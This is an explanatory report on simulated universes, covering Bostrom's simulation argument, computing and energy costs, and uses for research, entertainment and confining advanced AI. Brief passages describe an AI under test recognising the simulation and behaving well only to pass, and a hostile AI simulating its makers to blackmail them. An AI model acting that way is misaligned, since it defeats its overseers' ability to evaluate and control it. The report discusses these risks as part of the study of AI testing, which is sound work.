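# Simulated universes as research tools, entertainment and test environments for advanced AI

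## What a simulated universe is and why anyone would build one

A simulated universe is a computed world with its own rules, where events happen and agents can act. It need not copy our universe or be nearly as large. A town of a few hundred software characters counts if the computer works out what happens there from the town's rules and the characters' actions. Philosophers, futurists and AI researchers have proposed building such worlds to study societies and catastrophes, to entertain people, and to see how an advanced AI system behaves before it has access to the real world. Small simulations exist for all three purposes, but much of the philosophical writing concerns far larger ones that nobody can build yet.

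"Simulation" has more than one definition. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) uses it for any system that someone designs and creates to model other processes, and he includes systems that connect a living person to a virtual environment. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition on what an observer sees. A world W′ simulates a world W if it gives the same observations as W while using fewer computations than an intelligent observer would expect. A computer game does this when it draws only the walls that the player is looking at. This definition requires no maker, so dreams can qualify. Both definitions refer to something that the simulation imitates, so they fit a wholly invented world awkwardly. The term "simulated universe" covers invented worlds too. Fidelity, meaning how closely a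 simulation matches its target in the respects that matter for a stated purpose, is a separate matter and applies only where there is a target.

The host world is the world that contains the computer on which a simulation runs. Our world is the host world for every simulation that people run today, but if the characters in a future simulation built a computer and ran a simulation of their own, their world would be the host world for that simulation. An inhabitant is an agent that acts inside a simulated world, whether or not it is conscious. The foot soldiers in a strategy game are inhabitants, and so are the hypothetical simulated people that philosophers discuss.

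### How simulated worlds differ

Simulated universes differ most obviously in how much they simulate. Turchin and colleagues describe a range in space from a whole universe to one observer's experiences, and in time from trillions of years to a fraction of a second. Simulations also vary in detail, since one might track every atom and another only what someone inside it perceives. The largest and most detailed would need dozens of orders of magnitude more computation than the smallest, so builders have a strong incentive to build small ones.

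To stay convincing, though, a small world would have to add detail as its inhabitants went looking for it. The philosopher David Chalmers describes this problem in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his book *Reality+* (2022). He calls a simulation global if it covers a whole universe in detail and local if it covers only a part, such as one person, New York or the Earth. People in a local simulation talk to people elsewhere, watch the news and travel, so the simulated part can't stay fixed. The far side of the Moon, for example, would need revision once a spacecraft could photograph it. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999), the simulators have built only Southern California, and when the hero tries to drive to Nevada he meets "Road closed" signs and then mountains that turn into thin green lines.

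For research on societies, the number of minds matters more than the amount of space. Saad defines a large-scale social simulation as one that models at least tens of thousands of minds, some cognitive processing within each, and interactions between them. The cognitive requirement is low. Saad thought in 2023 that developers could already meet the definition by scaling up real-time strategy games, which simulate hundreds of interacting agents, and adding a rudimentary model of thought to each agent.

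Researchers have since passed the numerical threshold with more capable agents. Chopra (2025), in *New Paper at AAMAS 2025*, announced a design that scales simulations from hundreds of agents to millions, using agents guided by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of AI agents in social simulation, cites platforms that simulate millions of social-media users. It also cites Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, where tens of thousands of them reportedly produced governance structures, token economies and a religion. Moltbook is large enough for Saad's definition, but the definition also requires that a simulation be designed to model something else, and it is doubtful that Moltbook was. *Position* also cautions that agents can play assigned roles believably without making up a society. The number of agents also does not show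 how much of a mind each one models.

Simulated universes also differ in where their inhabitants' minds run. In some proposals, the rules that move the simulated rocks and rivers also compute the inhabitants' brains, so a blow to a simulated head would disturb the simulated thoughts. In others, the mind runs elsewhere and only its senses and movements connect to the world, as when a person plays a video game. Chalmers calls a simulated being wholly inside the simulation, brain included, a "pure sim". He calls a biological being outside the simulation a "biosim" if it receives all its sensory input from the simulation and acts back on it. Neo in *The Matrix* is a biosim because his brain lies in a pod in the host world. Chalmers still counts Neo as living in the simulation because Neo interacts with it, wherever his brain is. He expects worlds with biosims to be more common in the short term,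 since engineers know how to connect people to simulations but not how to simulate them. In the long term, he thinks pure simulations may become more common because the supply of biological brains is limited.

Much present-day work uses inhabitants that fit neither of Chalmers's two terms. When a language model controls a character in a game world, the model is not biological, and the game's physics does not compute it either. It runs as a separate program on the host world's hardware. It also brings what it learned from text written in the host world, which seriously complicates any attempt to test it without its knowledge.

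Proposals also differ on whether the inhabitants know they are in a simulation. Someone who puts on a headset to play a game knows, but Neo in *The Matrix* does not know until he takes a pill that wakes him in his pod. Chalmers points out that simulators could give inhabitants very strong evidence that they are in a simulation, for instance by showing them the program's source code or turning the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in the air, but that no inhabitant of any world could prove they are not in one, because a simulation could reproduce whatever evidence they offered. Turchin and colleagues expect that shortcuts in the computation could also leave traces visible from inside, and that simulators would have to correct what observers see or risk revealing the simulation.

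A simulated world may copy ours or be invented. Turchin and colleagues distinguish simulations of a past civilisation, simulations of a civilisation that could have existed, and fantasy worlds that could not have existed. The best-known kind of copy is the ancestor simulation, which simulates the mental history of the simulators' forebears in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. A copy may also be partial, with our geography and history but only an approximation of our physics. Anyone hoping to learn from a simulation must also consider whether it is what Chalmers calls pre-programmed, with the course of events fixed in advance, or open-ended, with an outcome that depends on the starting conditions and on what the inhabitants choose.

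### Simulators in fiction and philosophy

Fiction writers had worked through much of this decades earlier, and their first simulators were market researchers. In Frederik Pohl's *The Tunnel Under the World* (1955), an advertiser named Dorchin takes over a town after an explosion has killed its 21,000 people. He copies their minds into robots and makes them relive 15 June repeatedly while he counts how many respond to each sales pitch. His crews wipe the robots' memories every night, so that nobody who notices a flaw has time to spread the news and "wreck the validity of the tests". Pohl's town is a physical model on a table top, but Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), which the SF Encyclopedia's *Galouye, Daniel F* describes as in a sense a reworking of Pohl's story, moves the idea into a computer. Its simulated city replaces opinion polls, and almost none of the city's conscious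 inhabitants know what they are. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem considered what such inhabitants might be owed in *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*. His inventor Trurl builds a deposed tyrant a working kingdom in a box three feet long, and a colleague challenges him to prove "that you only imitated suffering, and did not create it". Trurl cannot, because he deliberately made such a proof impossible; a king who could tell that his subjects were puppets would not have enjoyed ruling them. According to Lem.pl's *A Kingdom in the Box*, the book containing the story, *The Cyberiad*, inspired the creator of the computer game *The Sims*. Lem's "Non Serviam" (1971) is a review of an imaginary book about "personoids", simulated persons who develop their own philosophies. In the passages that the weblog post *Personetics* (2005) reproduces, their experimenter can house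 up to a thousand of them, slow down or speed up their time, and "liquidate them, divide them, multiply them".

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the motives of simulators part of a formal argument. He assumes that a suitable computer program could be conscious and that a technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of ancestor simulations. He concludes that at least one of three propositions is true, without establishing which. *The Simulation Argument* lists them as follows: a species at our level has almost no chance of reaching technological maturity before it goes extinct; almost no mature civilisation is interested in running simulations of minds like ours; and you are almost certainly in a simulation.

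The arithmetic behind it is short. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach maturity, *i* the fraction of mature civilisations that want to run ancestor simulations, and *n* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. For every real history there are then *p* × *i* × *n* simulated ones. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

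*s* = *pin* / (*pin* + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand matures, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations. Then *pin* is 1,000 and *s* is about 99.9 per cent. With *n* that large, *s* stays low only if *p* or *i* is extremely close to zero, which gives the three alternatives. Bostrom gets from "nearly all such people are simulated" to "you almost certainly are" by adding a principle of indifference, under which someone who cannot tell which group they belong to should set their confidence by the groups' sizes.

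### The purposes of simulators

The value of *i* depends on what a civilisation with huge computing power would want from a simulation. Turchin and colleagues listed five purposes and made rough guesses at how many simulations each would need.

| Purpose | What the simulators would do | How many simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Confine the first general AI in a virtual world; play out different ways in which self-improving AI might arrive; generate training data | Tens to thousands for confinement; perhaps trillions for the arrival of AI; few for data |
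| Science | Estimate how often civilisations destroy themselves; rerun history from different starting conditions | Many, with no figure |
| Resurrection | Rebuild people who have died from the records they left | Possibly just one |
| Entertainment | Run games and personal worlds for advanced beings | Most of all simulations, if the present pattern continues |
| Measure manipulation | Create so many observers of a chosen kind that any given observer is probably one of them | No figure, but large by design |

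In the last purpose, "measure" means, roughly, the share of all experiences that are of a given kind. Turchin and colleagues imagine a benevolent AI that tries to counter the risk of other AIs creating vast amounts of suffering. It simulates so many happy observers that most observers who ever exist are happy. They say it is questionable whether this is feasible or desirable.

Turchin and colleagues drew up the list to work out what kind of simulation humanity would most probably be in, if it were in one, and they use the counts as weights. The counts are guesses with little derivation behind them. The categories are more useful, although the first groups together quite different cases. It includes both an AI confined by its makers and a hostile AI that simulates its makers to blackmail them, and the second is not really safety research. The entertainment category is extrapolated from films,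 games and books, and they themselves object that most people's lives seem too dull to be anyone's game.

This report examines three uses of simulated universes: research on societies and catastrophes, entertainment, and the testing of advanced AI. People already pursue all three in modest forms, and none requires conscious inhabitants. For example, Saad notes that a simulated nuclear winter could help planners prepare for recovery whether or not anyone inside it is conscious. Resurrection and measure manipulation, by contrast, achieve nothing unless the simulated people are conscious, and Saad gives only about a 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, even if technological progress continues over the next century. Barring a near-term catastrophe or regulation that halts progress, he gives a more than 90 per cent chance that at least thousands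 of large social simulations, with or without conscious minds, will run within a century for research, entertainment or economic purposes.

The three uses place different demands on a simulated world. In one research example, Saad suggests running many variations of the twenty-first century and counting the nuclear wars. The count would be worthless unless the simulated leaders made decisions as real ones do. A world built for entertainment can have whatever history and physics its players like, and the players can know that it is a game. Testing an advanced AI, which Saad calls virtual boxing, means confining a possibly dangerous system to a simulated environment to find out whether it is safe to release. The environment can be entirely invented, but the AI's behaviour inside it has to indicate how it would behave outside. The test may be misleading if the AI recognises it and behaves well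 only to pass.

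## How detailed a simulated world must be and what it would cost

The fidelity a simulation needs depends on its purpose, which may call for nearly exact physics or hardly any. Most nuclear powers no longer explode weapons to test them. They run simulations instead, as Jacob Cannell notes in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), an essay on AI design. Those simulations need the right physics, because if the program makes the metal slightly too easy to compress, it may show a full explosion where the real weapon would fizzle, and the output would look just as convincing.

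A bridge that collapses in a computer game needs far less detail. The pieces should fall roughly as players expect, everyone present should see the same collapse, and the bridge should still be down when a player comes back an hour later. The game doesn't have to predict whether real steel would have failed under that load, which a civil engineer would need to know. Cannell would test AI designs in worlds near this end of the range. He argues that an intelligent agent learns whatever physics its world has, so the exact rules don't matter much.

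### Computing only what someone observes

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) called it "obviously infeasible" to simulate our entire universe at the finest scale its physics allows, and proposed computing only what the simulated people could notice. A simulator could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant galaxies in highly compressed form. Ordinary objects in inhabited places might need continuous simulation, but microscopic events could be computed only when someone looked through a microscope.

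Video games already save work this way, with techniques called level of detail. A world built on the same principle would run roughly as follows.

1. The program divides the world into regions and keeps a short summary of each, such as "forest, forty deer, river in flood".
2. At every step it works out which regions an inhabitant can see, touch or affect.
3. For those regions it generates the individual trees and deer, in a way that fits the summary and anything inhabitants have already seen there.
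4. It applies fine-grained rules to what happens near inhabitants and coarse rules to everything else.
5. When the last inhabitant leaves, it reduces the region to a summary again, but keeps a record of whatever someone might check later, such as a name carved into a tree.

Cannell wants an engine that takes this much further. It would use nearly the same amount of computation to approximate any volume of space and time, from a cubic millimetre for a millisecond to an Earth-sized planet for a million years. At the finest level, neural networks would approximate the physics of solids and fluids. At the coarsest, something like a language model would just generate a story of what happened. The computation required would then stay almost constant as the world became more complex, and would grow in proportion to the number of observers or more slowly. Growth could be slower because agents who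 share most of their skills and memories can also share the computer memory that holds them, although Cannell warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind.

These are requirements an engine would have to meet, not measurements of an existing one. The claim about cost is plausible for a few inhabitants who stay in one valley and have no instruments. It becomes less plausible as they explore, because the record of what they have seen and changed keeps growing, and less plausible still when they build telescopes, which let each observer check much more.

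A simulator must compute some details even if no one inside the simulation observes them. Bostrom's example is a computer in the simulated world. Its users never see its circuits switching, but if they use it to factor a very large number, they can quickly check the answer by multiplication. The simulator therefore has to find the correct factors. Bostrom allows that a simulation may have to represent its inhabitants' computers down to the individual logic elements, and that this could eventually take more computing power than simulating their brains.

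He also suggests that a director who kept track of everyone's beliefs could see when somebody was about to look closely and fill in the detail in time. If an error slipped through, the director could edit the memories of whoever noticed it, or rerun the simulation from a few seconds earlier. This would keep up the illusion, but it would spoil an experiment on the inhabitants' behavior, because the director would have caused some of that behavior.

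### Bostrom's estimate

If the surroundings are that cheap, most of the cost lies in the minds. Bostrom estimated the cost of an ancestor simulation by counting brains alone. He took two figures for how much computation a human brain performs. One, about 10¹⁴ operations per second, scales up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers had already reproduced. The other, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. He then assumed that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, and that a year has 30 million seconds. The multiplication goes like this:

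100 billion × 50 × 30 million = 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life

1.5 × 10²⁰ × 10¹⁴ = 1.5 × 10³⁴ operations, at the low end

1.5 × 10²⁰ × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, at the high end

Bostrom's printed total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ is fifteen times lower than his own inputs give. The error dates from his 2001 draft of the paper, which counted only 3 million seconds in a year and printed 10³² to 10³⁵. He later corrected the length of the year and raised the total tenfold, but it was still fifteen times too low.

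The correction makes little difference to Bostrom's conclusion. He compares the total with the capacity of a hypothetical computer of about the mass of a large planet. It would perform 10⁴² operations per second, a rough figure from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury. Bostrom wrote that such a machine could simulate the whole mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its power for one second. At the corrected high end it would need fifteen millionths, so it could still simulate about 67,000 complete histories per second. Even if a brain needed a billion times more computation than his upper figure, one history would take about four hours. The argument depends much more on whether anyone ever builds such a computer.

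A simulator could also save computing power by simulating fewer minds in full. Turchin and colleagues expect simulations centred on one person to be among the most common because they need less computing power. Bostrom calls the other people in such a world "shadow-people", simulated only well enough that the one fully simulated person notices nothing odd. He points out that nobody knows how much less computing power they would need than fully simulated people. The saving may be small if a shadow-person has to keep up a convincing friendship for decades.

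Simulating particles instead of minds would take far more computation. The Earth contains roughly 3.6 × 10⁵¹ protons and neutrons. Even at one operation per particle, Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need more than a century to advance the Earth by one step, and each step would have to cover only a tiny fraction of a second. That one step takes about 240 trillion times as many operations as his upper estimate for all human lives combined. The true requirement would be far higher, because the number of values needed to describe a set of quantum particles exactly can double with each particle added. Even the largest ordinary supercomputers run out of memory after a few dozen particles. A quantum computer could avoid this doubling, but it would still have to simulate every particle in the Earth.

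### What the largest simulations of the universe leave out

Cosmologists simulate volumes on the scale of the observable universe by leaving out nearly everything small. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes Frontier-E, which follows the formation of galaxies and galaxy clusters in a cube 15.3 billion light-years on a side. Frontier-E is a hydrodynamic simulation, which computes the flow of gas as well as the pull of gravity. *OpenCosmo* (July 2026), which describes a public portal for such data, still called it the largest of that kind.

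The Frontier-E simulation has four trillion particles, half of them gas and half dark matter. The biggest earlier hydrodynamic simulations had just over a hundred billion gas particles. The run took 196 hours on 9,000 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached a peak of 513 quadrillion operations per second and wrote more than 100 petabytes of data. The team also simulated the same universe with gravity only, using two trillion particles, and that run finished in under twelve hours, so adding gas increased the computing time about sixteenfold.

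At this scale, one gas particle represents roughly the mass of a hundred million suns, according to *Modeling Galaxy Formation in Cosmological Simulations with CRK-HACC* (2025), which describes the code behind Frontier-E. The simulation therefore contains no individual stars, planets or living things. Where the gas becomes dense enough, the code uses simplified rules to model star formation, supernovae and black hole growth, along with the energy they return to the gas. Researchers call these rules subgrid models because they represent events smaller than the simulation can resolve.

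Frontiere and colleagues used smaller simulations to calibrate those rules against observations. If Frontier-E reproduces a property used in the calibration, the match is therefore only weak evidence that the rules are right. But the simulation is well suited to its purpose of helping astronomers interpret sky surveys. It contains about 570,000 galaxy clusters, while astronomers have observed fewer than 50,000, so they can study how clusters vary as well as what a typical one is like.

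At its sustained speed, the run's 196 hours of computing comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. That would run one human brain for about 94 years by Bostrom's lower figure, or about five weeks by his upper figure. Simulating a cube billions of light-years across can therefore take about as much computing as simulating a single human mind, depending on how much detail the simulator tries to capture in each.

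### Objections from physics and logic

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that the energy bill rules out any simulation of our world by a civilisation with our physics. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a body of energy *E* and radius *R* the maximum is

*I* = 2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits

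where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. He then uses a result from thermodynamics. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Assuming a computer as cold as the background radiation of space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, he gets the following costs just for setting up the simulation.

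| What is simulated | Finest detail | Information | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm (the Planck length) | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg; the visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ erg, roughly a globular cluster of stars turned entirely into energy |
| Earth in low detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg, about two minutes of sunlight |

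The low-detail Earth would run too slowly to be practical, even though it seems feasible in other respects. Vazza bases its resolution on the most energetic neutrinos detected after crossing the planet. To track them, the simulation must advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even on a black hole used as a computer, which he takes to be the fastest computer physics allows, one simulated second would take between 14 million and 100 million years.

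Edge and Brown (2026), who published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, reply in the weblog post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* that Bostrom never proposed computing any of this. They argue that a simulator has to produce the experience of reading a neutrino detector but doesn't have to simulate the neutrinos. They quote *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, where Bostrom says that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". According to Edge and Brown, Vazza gives this version a single paragraph, in which he says that once many simulated people do experiments, keeping their experiences consistent would soon become as demanding as simulating the planet.

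He doesn't show that it would, and he even grants in a footnote that a simulator could keep astrophysicists busy with fake data with modest extra resources. A simulator who can fake telescope data can presumably fake neutrino detector data too. Vazza also mentions his earlier finding that a few times 10¹⁶ bits are enough to describe how the large-scale web of galaxies evolves statistically, which is more than a hundred orders of magnitude below his figure for the whole universe. He is probably right that a simulation free of errors at every scale would need far more, but few purposes require one.

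Vazza's thermodynamic formula can also be applied to Bostrom's estimate. If each of the 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations erased one bit at the same temperature of 2.7 kelvin, the minimum energy would be what a one-gigawatt power station produces in about four and a half days. Real computers are far less efficient, and cooling one to that temperature takes a lot of energy. Even so, the physical limits that rule out a complete copy of the Earth comfortably allow a world computed around its observers, and a small invented world even more easily. A common reply to Vazza is that the host world may have different physics, which he accepts could make the simulation possible. That may help someone who wonders whether we are simulated, but not someone planning to build a simulation here.

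Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, use logic to argue for an even stronger conclusion, that the universe cannot be a simulation. They treat a complete theory of physics as a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if such a system is consistent and can express arithmetic, some true statements in its language have no proof within it. Faizal and colleagues take some of those statements to be physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They infer that reality contains something no algorithm can generate, and therefore that no simulation can generate it, since any simulation is an algorithm.

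The argument's weak step is its move from statements that nobody can prove to events that no computer can produce. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, a reply to the paper, reduces the dispute to whether limits on deciding questions about a process are also limits on running it, which they are not. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A few lines of code can run any starting pattern, but no program can decide for every pattern whether it will eventually die out.

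Faizal and colleagues cite undecidable questions from real physics, such as whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. But this question has been shown to be undecidable only for idealised materials of unlimited size, and a computer can work out the gap for any finite model, given enough time. Faizal and colleagues also appeal to "non-algorithmic understanding" to reach the truths that proof cannot. In *The Meta-Theory of Everything*, Smith and Stocks (2026) regard this as closer to "theology or poetry" than to physics. Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to a complete copy of our universe, because an invented world has no physics beyond its program.

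Sensitivity to initial conditions is a more practical problem. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. No plausible amount of computing would let anyone predict who wins a particular election in 2080 by simulating the real twenty-first century.

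Drift from real history isn't a problem for an invented world, which has no real history to match. It also matters less for research that measures how often something happens over many runs. In Saad's count of nuclear wars, for example, small errors in the starting state may average out over the runs, though errors in how the simulated leaders make decisions would not.

Computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, limits the shortcuts a simulation can take. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out its state after a million steps is to carry out all million. Level-of-detail methods depend on skipping steps, which such a process doesn't allow. If nobody visits a simulated valley for a century, the program has to compute the hundred years or make up a plausible result. A made-up result is fine in a game as long as it contradicts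 nothing that players remember, but it would be worthless to an ecologist who built the simulation to learn what happens to an undisturbed valley.

A simulation of the world that contains it faces a related limit. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that such a simulation cannot both include its own computer and run ahead of real events, although it can leave that computer out without contradiction. The limit does not affect simulations of separate, invented worlds, but it matters when governments use a simulation of our own society to make decisions. Society then reacts to the forecasts, and a model that leaves itself out will not account for that reaction.

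## Simulated worlds as research instruments

Researchers have only one case, still unfinished, from which to estimate how often a century like ours ends in nuclear war. Saad proposes simulating the century many times. Researchers could then treat the share of simulations with a nuclear war as evidence about the real risk. The same simulations could show how often a climate catastrophe leads to a global war or a pandemic, and whether a proposed safeguard helps. Nobody can run these experiments on the real world. Even where real data exist, Saad thinks simulated data might be cheaper, faster to collect and easier to control.

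The argument needs three premises:

1. The simulated centuries start out like ours in whatever affects the risk of nuclear war, such as which countries have the weapons and who is allied with whom.
2. There are enough runs to tell a real frequency from luck.
3. The program's rules contain the real causes of nuclear war, at about their real strength.

The first premise is demanding, but it doesn't require an exact copy of the Earth, since details like the shape of a wave don't cause wars. Enough computing power would satisfy the second. The third is the hardest to meet, because researchers would already need to know a good deal about what causes nuclear wars to build a simulation for studying those causes.

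### Why more runs do not correct a wrong model

Suppose that every century brings twenty serious crises between nuclear powers, and that each real crisis has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of at least one such war in a century is then

1 − (199/200)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

Now suppose that the programmers make their simulated leaders slightly too calm, so that a simulated crisis escalates only 1 time in 500. The simulated chance is

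1 − (499/500)²⁰ ≈ 3.9 per cent

With more runs, the researchers get an increasingly precise estimate of the wrong number.

| Simulated centuries | Centuries with a nuclear war (average) | Estimate, with 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3.9 ± 3.8 per cent |
| 10,000 | 392 | 3.9 ± 0.4 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 39,200 | 3.92 ± 0.04 per cent |

In general, if *p* is the simulated probability, *b* the gap between it and the real one, and *n* the number of runs, the expected squared error of the estimate is

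*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

More runs shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first, so *b* stays at 5.6 percentage points here. Changing the starting conditions from run to run doesn't help either, because every run has the same calm leaders. The researchers could vary the leaders as well, but the answer would then depend on which kinds of leader they included and in what proportions, and they don't know the right mix.

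The historical record is little help in choosing between the two models. The chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war is about 92 per cent if the risk is 9.5 per cent a century, and about 97 per cent if it is 3.9 per cent, so the absence of one since 1945 is consistent with both. Simulation is attractive here because there is so little data, but for the same reason the simulation is very hard to check.

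A model with this flaw could still be useful for comparing policies. If a hotline between capitals halves the chance that a crisis escalates, the real risk falls from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent and the simulated risk from 3.9 to 2.0 per cent, so researchers would correctly conclude that hotlines roughly halve the risk. But the model would have to represent accurately how leaders use a hotline, and a simulated president who always answers would mislead the researchers about that too.

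Archaeologists have met the same problem in a much easier case. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010), in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*, discuss a simulation by Dean and colleagues of the Anasazi, a people who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800. Each agent was a household of five. When its maize harvest fell below what it needed, it planted a new plot and sometimes moved house. The researchers used soil analysis and tree rings to work out how much maize each hectare could have produced. The simulation reproduced the rise and fall in the number of households, although its totals were too high. The real Anasazi left the valley around 1300, after years of drought, but in the simulation a small population stayed until 1350, even when the researchers varied the parameters. Dean and colleagues concluded that something outside the model had drawn the last families away,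 perhaps ties to households that were already leaving. They could spot the error because they knew from excavations when the valley emptied, whereas researchers simulating a war in 2080 would have no such record to check against.

Some simulations can be useful without reproducing the real causes of what they simulate. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich call a model predictively valid if it matches data that its builders did not use, and structurally valid if it also produces its results in the way the real system does. In 1955 Norman Phillips built a model of the atmosphere from accepted physical laws, but its winds became disordered after about four weeks. Akio Arakawa later stabilised such models by assuming that the atmosphere conserves kinetic energy. This assumption is false, because friction turns some of the energy into heat, but his model matched the observed winds for much longer. Meteorologists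 could accept the false assumption because they could compare the output with real weather. Someone counting nuclear wars in simulated worlds has nothing to compare the count with and would have to rely on structural validity.

Research on the effects of a nuclear war has better prospects. Saad cites a 2022 study in which Xia and colleagues simulated how nuclear war would affect the world's food supply and estimated that a large war between the United States and Russia would kill five billion people. The simulation takes the war as given, and many of the rules for what follows come from physics and crop science, which both have plenty of data. No comparable science exists for predicting what a frightened head of government will do.

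### Unknown technologies, changing values and misuse

Saad also suggests using simulations to identify "black balls" in advance. These are technologies that by default destroy any civilisation that creates them. A society that found one in a simulation could avoid building it, or build it only with precautions. But the simulation has to include the technology's real effects, and nobody can program in a physical process that hasn't been discovered. A program that made up plausible inventions wouldn't show which ones our physics permits. The proposal makes more sense for a technology whose workings scientists already understand, where the open question is how governments, companies and terrorists would respond to it.

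He is particularly hopeful about research on values. Changes in a society's moral and political views over generations probably affect which risks it takes, but nobody can test this on a real population, and the historical data are noisy and sparse. A simulation could start societies with different mixtures of values, such as more or less attachment to tradition, and record how the mixtures change, how each society copes with disasters, and whether any set of values becomes permanent.

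In a famous 1971 model, the economist Thomas Schelling gave simulated agents a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind and let them move. Mixed neighbourhoods became segregated. The model proves that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, but not that they produced it in any real city. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, point out that the model leaves out structural racism, white flight and redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. They still value it as a thought experiment because it is simple enough to understand completely. A simulation of values could similarly show, for example, that a tolerant majority can lose out to an intolerant minority under some conditions, but not whether those conditions hold in a real country.

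All of this research could also do harm. War games can help attackers as well as defenders, and a totalitarian government could use simulations of values to learn how to make its own values permanent. Saad gives a cautionary example from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses machine learning to look for new drugs, normally penalises its model for proposing toxic molecules. While preparing for a conference, its researchers rewarded toxicity instead. Within six hours, the model had identified 40,000 molecules with predicted toxicity above a threshold set by one of the most toxic chemical warfare agents. The researchers, who had worked in the field for decades, admitted that they had given little thought to misuse.

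The analogy with simulated societies is imperfect, because a dictator can't test a forecast of the next century as easily as chemists can synthesise and test a molecule. But an inaccurate simulation can also be dangerous if someone believes it. In one of Saad's imagined futures, a regional power concludes from war games and economic models that its neighbours will attack within a decade, strikes first, and starts a global nuclear war. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* considers the stranger risk that, if our own world is a simulation, such research could end it.

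Better AI might make these simulations unnecessary before anyone builds them. If a superintelligent system could work out the risk of nuclear war directly, nobody would need to simulate a million centuries. Saad thinks this could happen but shouldn't be assumed. His most convincing reason is that even a superintelligence would have limited computing power. It could not calculate a society's future from fundamental physics, so it would have to approximate, and simulation is often a good way to do that. It would also face the same shortage of evidence about how leaders behave in nuclear crises. Another of his reasons is that detailed software copies of human brains might arrive decades before superintelligence, though by 2023 he already found this less plausible. Researchers have since found a quicker way to fill their simulations with inhabitants that talk and plan.

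### Language models as stand-ins for people

Social scientists have simulated societies since the 1970s with agent-based models, in which many agents follow rules and the researcher watches what they produce together. Larooij and Törnberg describe long-standing complaints that the agents were too simple to pass for people and that the models had too little connection to data. Language models seemed to address the first complaint, since they can talk, remember and give reasons.

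*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set off the recent wave. It put 25 agents in Smallville, a small simulated town that resembles *The Sims*. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each agent's job and relationships and used ChatGPT to produce its behaviour. Each agent had a record, in ordinary English, of everything it had experienced. Before an agent acted, the program retrieved the memories that scored highest on relevance, recency and importance. From time to time, the program drew broader conclusions from the memories, such as what the agent thought of a neighbour, and used them to plan the agent's day, first in outline and then in detail. It added both the conclusions and the plans to the record.

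The researchers told one agent that she wanted to give a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents passed on invitations, asked each other out and turned up together at the right time. When the researchers removed the agents' memory, reflection or planning, they became less believable. The agents' most common mistakes were failing to retrieve the right memory, inventing details about what had happened, and speaking too formally.

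Believability was the right standard for the game characters and rehearsal tools that Park and colleagues had in mind. It is a weak standard for science, because a simulated town can behave in ways that no real town would even when each of its residents seems plausible.

A second project tested agents against particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. Participants then filled in surveys, took part in five published experiments and played five economic games for real money, and they repeated the measures two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model what a participant had told them, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions whose answers they had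 held back. A 2026 revision, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reports these results on the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire:

| How the prediction was made | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 per cent |
| Model given age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4 per cent |
| Model given the interview | 69.4 per cent |
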